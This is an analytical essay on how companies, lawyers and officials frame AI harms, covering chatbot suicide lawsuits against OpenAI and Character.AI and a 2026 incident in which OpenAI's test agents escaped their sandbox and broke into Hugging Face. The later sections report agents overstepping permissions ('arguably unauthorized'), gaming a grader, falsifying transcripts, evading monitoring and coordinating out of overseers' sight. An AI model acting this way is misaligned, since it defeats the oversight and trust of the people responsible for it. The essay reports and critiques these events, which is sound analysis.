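Anthropic stood to gain from an alarming account of what hackers had done with Claude. A company has the opposite incentive when a family blames its chatbot for a death, because reassurance protects sales and an admission could be expensive in court. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, faced one of the earliest American cases. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. By 1 December 2026 OpenAI was defending 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

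### Three explanations of one death

The Raines blamed Adam's death on a defective product, alleging that ChatGPT became his confidant and then helped him plan his death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the family calling the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices".

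OpenAI answered in November 2025 with two other explanations: that Adam had broken the rules, and that he was already ill. PC Gamer quoted the company as attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company concluded that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

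All three explanations could be partly right, much as loose permissions and an AI agent's choice both contributed to Amazon's outage. Someone who already has suicidal thoughts is at greater risk even without a chatbot, and may also be more vulnerable to a careless one. OpenAI's evidence shows that Adam was vulnerable, but it can't show that he would have died anyway. The family's account is also incomplete. Nearly everyone who used the same product survived, so its design can't be the whole explanation.

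The word "unforeseeable" is the hardest part of OpenAI's answer to defend. A month earlier, the company had written that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies" and that some ChatGPT conversations would therefore involve it. Defendants tend to list every available defence at the start because they may lose any they leave out. The misuse clause is therefore better evidence of which defences OpenAI's lawyers wanted to preserve than of what the company believed.

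Both sides also counted messages. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. A message that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the 100 or more referrals that OpenAI cited in its defence. These totals don't show whether ChatGPT discouraged Adam more than it encouraged him. The 377 flags suggest that OpenAI's software detected the danger while the conversations were still going on.

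OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. A reader would need the transcripts to check this, but the company said it had given them to the court under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. That counts somewhat in the family's favour, since publication would embarrass whichever side had quoted misleadingly.

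### OpenAI's percentages and the press's counts

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so readers can convert the percentages into approximate numbers of people.

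| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Some users belong in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total.

OpenAI called the conversations "extremely rare" and gave percentages, which others converted into numbers of people. The Decoder and the Australian Psychological Society both reported 1.2 million and 560,000 people. heise online's *ChatGPT* rounded up to "millions" of people discussing suicidal plans every week. Apart from that rounding, the percentage and the count are equally accurate. The percentage is reassuring because readers picture one user, whose chance of being in the group is about 1 in 670, while the count is alarming because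 they picture the whole group, which is enough people to fill a large city.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) begins with the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week "to improve their daily lives", but gives no new figure for those in distress. If the October rate still held, about 1.35 million of these users showed signs of suicidal planning. Counting the people a product helps while giving only a percentage for those who may be in danger is a double standard that tends to deflate the threat.

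The choice of unit also affects how large the problem looks. OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05 per cent of messages. That was a third of the share it reported for users, even though the message count included implicit signs and the user count included only explicit ones. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The annual total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to more than 60 million, if they were different people each week.

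No one outside OpenAI knows how many of the 1.2 million were really planning suicide. In a footnote, the company said it has to accept some false alarms from its software to catch enough real cases, but it did not say how many false alarms there were. If the true rate were 0.05 per cent and the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, the reported rate would still be 0.15 per cent, and about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The true number could also be higher than 1.2 million, because people often hide such plans.

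OpenAI said that an update had cut the responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide by 65 per cent, but did not say how common they had been. They could have fallen from 20 per cent of responses to 7, or from 1 per cent to 0.35. The company was more open about its tests on deliberately difficult conversations. In those about suicide, the new model met the standard 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the version of GPT-5 released in August. In those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27 per cent to 92. OpenAI pointed out that such tests exaggerate everyday failure rates, but it had little to gain from revealing that its August model had failed nearly three-quarters of the tests in this second group.

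One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after these improvements. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy and kept doing so after he expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Those words are ordinary in a discussion of ancient ethics, so the count is weak evidence. The allegation that the chatbot continued is much more serious. Even if the court accepts it, one failure would be consistent with a model that responds well more than nine times in ten.

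### The missing comparison

Neither the 0.15 per cent figure nor the 1.2 million figure shows whether ChatGPT caused anyone's suicidal thoughts. Finding out would require a comparison with how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT have such thoughts, which OpenAI did not provide.

Public statistics don't show whether OpenAI's figure is high. In a large US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them planned for only one week, about 0.03 per cent of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, and OpenAI's figure would look high. If the planning typically lasted six weeks, the weekly rate would be 0.16 per cent, almost the same as OpenAI's. The survey did not record how long people's planning lasted. It also covered only US adults, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world. Many people with suicidal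 plans would never mention them to a chatbot, and others may turn to one because they have nobody else to tell.

A similar calculation shows how little can be inferred from the number of lawsuits. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have around 72,000 suicides a year, even if ChatGPT affected none of them. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore not evidence that users die by suicide more often than other people, but they don't rule it out either. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, and national statistics would probably not reveal the change.

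### Evidence on cause

Research published in 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence about whether chatbots contribute to such deaths but does not settle the question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial had no group without a chatbot and did not study suicide.

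In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found 38 whose use of chatbots might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number may be higher because doctors may not have asked about chatbots, but some of the 38 might have become just as ill without using them.

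Chatbots can also help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a chatbot built for therapy than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot's conversations, which nobody does for most ChatGPT users. A general-purpose chatbot might prevent some deaths and contribute to others, and the available studies do not show which effect is larger.

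Courts consider individual cases, so a jury can decide whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death without knowing whether it raises the suicide rate. Transcripts can show what he believed at the start, what the chatbot told him and how his plans changed afterwards. That evidence can be persuasive about him while revealing almost nothing about the effect on the other 800 million users. Similarly, a reassuring average across users would not clear OpenAI in a case where the chatbot had plainly encouraged someone to die by suicide.

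### How reliable "AI psychosis" is as a category

The press and social media use "AI psychosis" to describe losing touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. It is not a recognised diagnosis. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes one of the better-documented cases. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe, while talking to a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

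*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. This makes it plausible that chatbots feed delusions. But many of the participants came from a support group, and the study didn't compare them with people who had talked to chatbots as much and stayed well.

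The word "psychosis" may be too broad. Morrin and colleagues (2025) reviewed reported cases in *Delusions by Design?* and found mainly delusions, with little sign of the hallucinations or disordered thinking common in illnesses such as schizophrenia. The label also covers both people who were already ill and worked AI into their delusions and people who might have stayed well without it. It can usefully prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, but it is too loose for counting cases. OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent is not a count of such cases either, because the company included possible symptoms whatever their cause.

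### Generalising from a few cases

Lawyers, campaigners and politicians have reasons to make the danger look larger. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, told Fortune that OpenAI's decision to release the model had raised its valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars "but it cost Adam his life". His statement presents the disputed question of what caused the death as settled. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology, credits the case with building momentum for AI regulation in its *Litigation Case Study*. The study also notes that others retold Adam's story in a Senate hearing, a letter from two attorneys general and a federal trade commissioner's statement. This repetition made one death more prominent but added no evidence about how common such deaths are.

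Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 and said that too many children, including some in Kentucky, had "fallen prey to this manipulative technology", according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The complaint highlights the deaths of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 13-year-old in Colorado, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Coleman also cited the thousands of Kentucky minors who log on to the service, a figure that measures exposure rather than harm.

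The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* describes a letter warning twelve AI companies to stop hurting children. The letter's most specific evidence was a set of internal Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children. The documents were damning for Meta but provided no evidence about Apple or Anthropic, which also received the letter.

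Many of the people in these cases were adults, although politicians talk mostly about children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died in five of the first coordinated cases, and three of them were between 23 and 48. The category is also widening. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit over medical advice, which raises different questions from a suicide. A rising total of "chatbot deaths" can therefore mislead by grouping dangers that differ in kind and likelihood, as the term "weapons of mass destruction" did before the Iraq war.

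On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had used the same outside lawyers and that the complaints shared long identical passages, which suggests that the suits did not come from eight separate investigations. The alleged harms range from suicide to poor tax advice. The central charge is still strong because it directly concerns threat deflation. The states accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public, without good grounds, that its products were safe, and they could in principle prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

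### What internal documents have added

Some of the most quotable inside evidence in the complaints was already public. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites a warning by OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which Jan Leike, a departing researcher, posted on social media in May 2024. It also quotes an employee's remark, printed in the Washington Post that July, that colleagues planned the launch party for GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, before they knew whether it was safe. Both support the claim that OpenAI rushed its testing, though neither was about suicide.

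Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was explaining an update it released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days, so the admission is weaker evidence about how the model behaved in other months. Adam had died two weeks before that update.

Company records have been more useful for showing who used the chatbots and what the companies could detect. The 377 flagged messages are one example. Another comes from Kentucky's complaint, which cites Character.AI's records of 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025. More than 2.1 million of them belonged to users who gave an age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Children therefore held about a tenth of the accounts, not counting those who lied about their age. The records make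 it hard for the company to deny knowing it had young users, but they do not show how many were harmed.

### Rulings, settlements and a bankruptcy

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the characters' output was protected speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, said the judge had found that the outputs "are not protected speech". A Mondaq article advising AI companies on such lawsuits said that whether the chatbot was a product "remained open". The first summary overstated the ruling and the second understated it, each in the direction that suited its readers. The judge assumed the family's allegations were true, as courts do at that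 stage, so the ruling was not evidence of what caused Sewell's death.

Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Companies settle even weak cases to avoid publicity, so the settlement reveals little about whether chatbots caused the harm the families alleged. It also ended the best early chance for a jury to examine the evidence.

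The cases against OpenAI have moved slowly. California's courts combined the first twelve in February 2026, and OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" until the facts came out. That is a fair request in a lawsuit, although cigarette makers also profited from prolonging doubt. A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, which would exempt OpenAI from the stricter rules on defective products. In April a federal judge let a separate suit over a murder and suicide proceed, deciding only that it need not wait for a similar suit in state court. The Courthouse News headline, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, was stronger than the ruling.

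Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNN put the lawsuits in its headline, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also pointed to the company's trouble earning revenue. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that the product was dangerous, since an expensive service with too little income can fail without any lawsuits.

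Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took effect in November 2025. The company gave up part of what it offered young users, so it evidently thought that either the danger or the legal risk was serious. Kentucky replied that children could get around the ban by entering a false birthday, The Record reported. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a large group of states told the court that any buyer should have to check ages properly, because a new owner could drop the voluntary ban.

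Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, so families still suing Character.AI may wait longer for its internal records, or settle for a share of the company's remaining assets without seeing those records.

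## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

When families blamed ChatGPT for a death, OpenAI had a strong incentive to play down the chatbot's role. Its incentives were mixed in July 2026, after AI agents it was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Stressing the agents' skill would alarm regulators, but it would also advertise the models and make the failure to contain them easier to forgive. The facts came out over four months from Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside researchers and California's attorney general.

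### The victim's account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but it did not know whose system it was. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses wrongly assumed that the attacker was human.

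Hugging Face had two reasons to favour this account. A breach is less embarrassing if the attacker was new and formidable, and the company's business depends on open models, which the disclosure recommended. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an intruder. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and advised other companies to have a model of their own ready. They added that this was not an argument against filters. They also admitted that the intruder had come in through flaws in Hugging Face's own software, and they based the claim about AI, which proved right, on a log of more than 17,000 events.

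### What OpenAI said first

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" on ExploitGym, the benchmark for building attacks, with the usual safety filters off. The admission was credible because it was damaging, although OpenAI had told Hugging Face the day before and could hardly have kept it secret for long.

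The rest of the statement was more flattering to OpenAI. It called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", described the test environment as "highly isolated", and said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The suspicious activity did set off an alarm at OpenAI on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

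OpenAI had labelled these findings preliminary, and outsiders soon wanted more information. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, had dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive called for the release of the details and for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request for computing power illustrates that a victim can also gain from a large incident.

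At the end of July Hugging Face published a 23-page analysis. OpenAI had contributed to it, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own publication that day was an update of seven bullet points. In the update, OpenAI disclosed that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, so anyone who had read the first statement as describing its next product was wrong. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used two of the accounts to further the attack and only read the contents of the other two. In brackets, OpenAI mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations", an early sign that Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

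The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) described two autonomous agents, but there were two models running as hundreds of agents. Accounts of the attack's length range from two and a half days to four and a half, apparently because some include only the time inside Hugging Face's systems.

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI's speakers revealed that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that a similar incident had occurred inside OpenAI days before the attack (SC Media, 2026). In early July, agents had overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but two days later the agents had a new message board.

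That was embarrassing to tell a room of security professionals, but the speakers drew a more convenient lesson from the episode. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) records that they called it a "watershed moment" and warned organisations to invest in autonomous defences. OpenAI's first statement had already invited security teams to apply for special access to its models. The incident did show a need for better defences, but it showed at least as clearly that AI companies needed to secure their own tests, for which OpenAI had no product to sell.

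### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

On 26 August OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they show how much people inside the company had seen before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another on an internal server. One uses a stranger's exposed credential to look for a file on Hugging Face. |
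| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and the notes. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the server. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. |
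| 10–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own research systems, until an alarm leads staff to begin stopping the tests. |

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alarm may mean only that the test is working. But the responders had already connected the activity to a message board that the agents were not supposed to have, and the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know this. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That wording is too generous, because staff had noticed the signals twice at the time. OpenAI also wrote, in a heading of its technical report, that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", although a few pages later it explains how the agents got out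 of that environment.

### METR's investigation

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings the same day. Two of its researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, had worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on what the agents did.

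OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

These counts can make the threat seem larger or smaller than it was. The seven hundred attackers were copies of two models, about 95 per cent of them the unreleased one, so a single set of habits appeared hundreds of times. Nearly all the agents that were established on the board joined in, which is easy to miss because most of the agents OpenAI launched never used it.

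OpenAI first said, in July, that the models wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was graded. Many of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible because the assigned flaw could not lead to a successful attack. The agents soon found other ways to work out the hidden values that served as proof of success, but they had read that a grader would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

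METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications by the agent itself. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated grader, not humans. This motive is less sinister than hostility to people but more troubling than a search for an answer key, because the agents were trying to deceive whatever was judging them.

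### How independent it was

The researchers spent six days on site, three times as long as first planned. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done, how good its internal investigation was and its plans for repair. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

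Nearly everything on the agreed list concerned the agents, and the list left out much about the company. The public therefore has an outside account of how the agents schemed, but only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped them. Even if everything METR wrote is accurate, the record as a whole emphasises AI behaviour over management.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. The tone is probably kinder than it would otherwise have been.

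The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR warned that the model's summaries might be too charitable about deception or might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* listed METR's admission that the model might have lied among its key points. The totals are more reliable than the anecdotes because they rest largely on the message logs, and METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to check that its transcripts covered nearly all the agents involved.

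OpenAI's conduct during the visits counts in its favour. The first set of about 285 transcripts had been selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a much fuller set. A company trying to steer the result would have had little reason to do this, and METR did contradict OpenAI's first account of the motive. It is fair to call METR's findings about the agents independent, but not the choice of what to investigate.

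### The discovery about May

In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs of earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. According to a Reuters story published in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to look for a way in. There was no evidence that they found one.

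OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event in its August report. The report describes an agent that used an exposed credential to look for a file it needed, but gives no indication that agents had also probed the site for weaknesses. Amazon's later statement about its outages had left a similar gap.

Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the activity in May "could've prevented the later incident". Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the May probing was part of the July attack, but the argument is still plausible because an investigation in May might have uncovered the agents' habit of leaving messages for one another, which did lead to the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller favours a pause in AI development, and the two outside experts who supported the attribution to OpenAI came from a security vendor, SentinelOne, and an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective.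 All three had some interest in the incident seeming more serious, but OpenAI did not deny that the agents were its own.

Outsiders found other cases, including activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public library of software. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff did not realise their agents were responsible until the Nightingale Collective found the activity. OpenAI had said in July that it had identified nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. That may still be correct, but the assurance is weaker if OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' activity on RubyGems.

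OpenAI disputed that the wiki activity was hacking. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* reported that the company had treated the episode as "research misalignment" rather than a conventional security incident, and had promised rules for disclosing such cases. The label matters because companies have established practices for reporting security incidents but almost none for reporting misbehaviour in research, so an event labelled as research misalignment can stay private without anyone deciding to hide it.

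### California's lawsuit

Meanwhile, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states wanted answers from the company, and stated that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. The model had actually escaped from a test, which is a different failure from releasing it and arguably a worse one.

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. His legal argument is more careful than the slogan in the title of his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which was aimed at voters. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta objects to press reports and company statements that evoke "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He calls the attack "entirely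 foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Bonta also warns that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that any product that depends on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk next time. He can consistently call the models dangerous and the attack foreseeable, since the danger made the attack foreseeable. But a warning about so many products is too broad for any evidence to test. The complaint is also harsher than the published record on one point. It states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI's timeline begins with the company's own alarm on 19 July. OpenAI may have told investigators something different.

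The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap of more than 50 may reflect concealment, but it could also consist largely of minor events, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have. Bonta blames the company for this uncertainty, alleging that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

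California attorney general Rob Bonta had a stake in who was blamed. A year earlier, he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in exchange for binding security commitments (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, citing Politico). After the attack, critics could ask whether those commitments had been strong enough. A lawsuit shifts attention to whether OpenAI kept them. His stake doesn't weaken the evidence, most of which comes from OpenAI itself.

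The fines may be small by OpenAI's standards. California asked for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways. An order to change how the company tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter more than a fine of that size.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs had reported similar events, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI missed its own warnings. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published. Bonta used those disclosures against the company, citing its announcement in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been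 able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other labs may conclude that disclosing incidents gives prosecutors evidence, though they may also notice that OpenAI's silence about the other incidents became part of the case.

### How rogue the agents were

The word "rogue" fits the agents in one respect. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some recognised that they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," but then decided that the goal took priority.

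OpenAI's August summary went further and described an "ecosystem" in which agents divided their labour and called themselves a "swarm". The agents really were organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents with little time left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances but might teach the rest something. METR judged that the group reached some goals that no single agent could have reached.

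The agents were not very successful as a society, though. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. By the end of the period METR examined, they had not found a general way to fool the grader, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination had helped and how much had distracted them. They spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. METR's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol applies especially here because that model helped select the most striking anecdotes.

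OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised messages grew out of that training. It also found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, and that the training then reinforced it. This makes the episode less mysterious than a spontaneous revolt, but no more comforting, because the same kind of training could produce the same habits in the next model.

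Some commentary went well past the evidence. In Infosecurity Magazine, Muncaster (2026) quoted a sales director at the technology firm Advania UK as saying that the agent "chose to deceive people, create false identities, build credibility". METR's main findings concern agents that deceived a grading program and influenced one another, not a campaign to win people's trust, though METR did describe an agent that gave a malicious change on Hugging Face an innocent-looking label.

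### A badly secured test

Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep took the opposite view in the same article. Thomas argued that the AI did not design the experiment, lower the guardrails or decide to carry on after the warning signs: "Humans did that." OpenAI's own timeline supports this account. It shows that staff switched off the filters, gave the agents shared access to a server that could reach the internet, let the test continue in June and restarted it two days after discovering that agents had taken over the server.

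Hugging Face made mistakes as well. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* described the attack as noisy and its techniques as old. Hugging Face's software had noticed the intrusion but failed to alert a person in time. Kyle Ryan of Pensar, a security start-up, called the break-in "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". People who sell security benefit from the idea that better security would have worked, but Hugging Face's first disclosure supports them, since the company promised in it that alerts would reach a responder within minutes.

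The Next Web made too much of another remark, by Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, that what happened "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The article used this to argue that the whole story was less frightening than it had seemed, but it also reported that the remark was about several of the four outside accounts. The attack on Hugging Face itself required the agents to find previously unknown flaws there and in OpenAI's server software. OpenAI repaired the server, but the agents found another way out about a day after the tests resumed.

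Human error and a dangerous model can therefore both be part of the explanation. The agents would probably have stayed inside the test environment if they had been much weaker, because they could not have found the flaws, or if their machines had had no route to the internet. A setup that was adequate for last year's models may also be reckless for this year's, and OpenAI was well placed to know this because the test was meant to measure how good its models had become at hacking.

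OpenAI's first statement exaggerated the power of its models and played down the weakness of its own controls. "Highly isolated" made the escape seem harder than it was, and "unprecedented" made it seem impossible to expect, although OpenAI had dealt with a milder version two weeks before. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the people who wrote the statement had heard about the earlier alarms. The company had corrected most of this itself by late August, but by then the first version had shaped the coverage for five weeks.

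### The suspicion of a stunt

The attack itself is hard to dismiss as advertising, because Hugging Face found the intrusion, reported it to the police and announced it before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Still, after GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, it was natural to suspect that a lab was again advertising its model by calling it dangerous.

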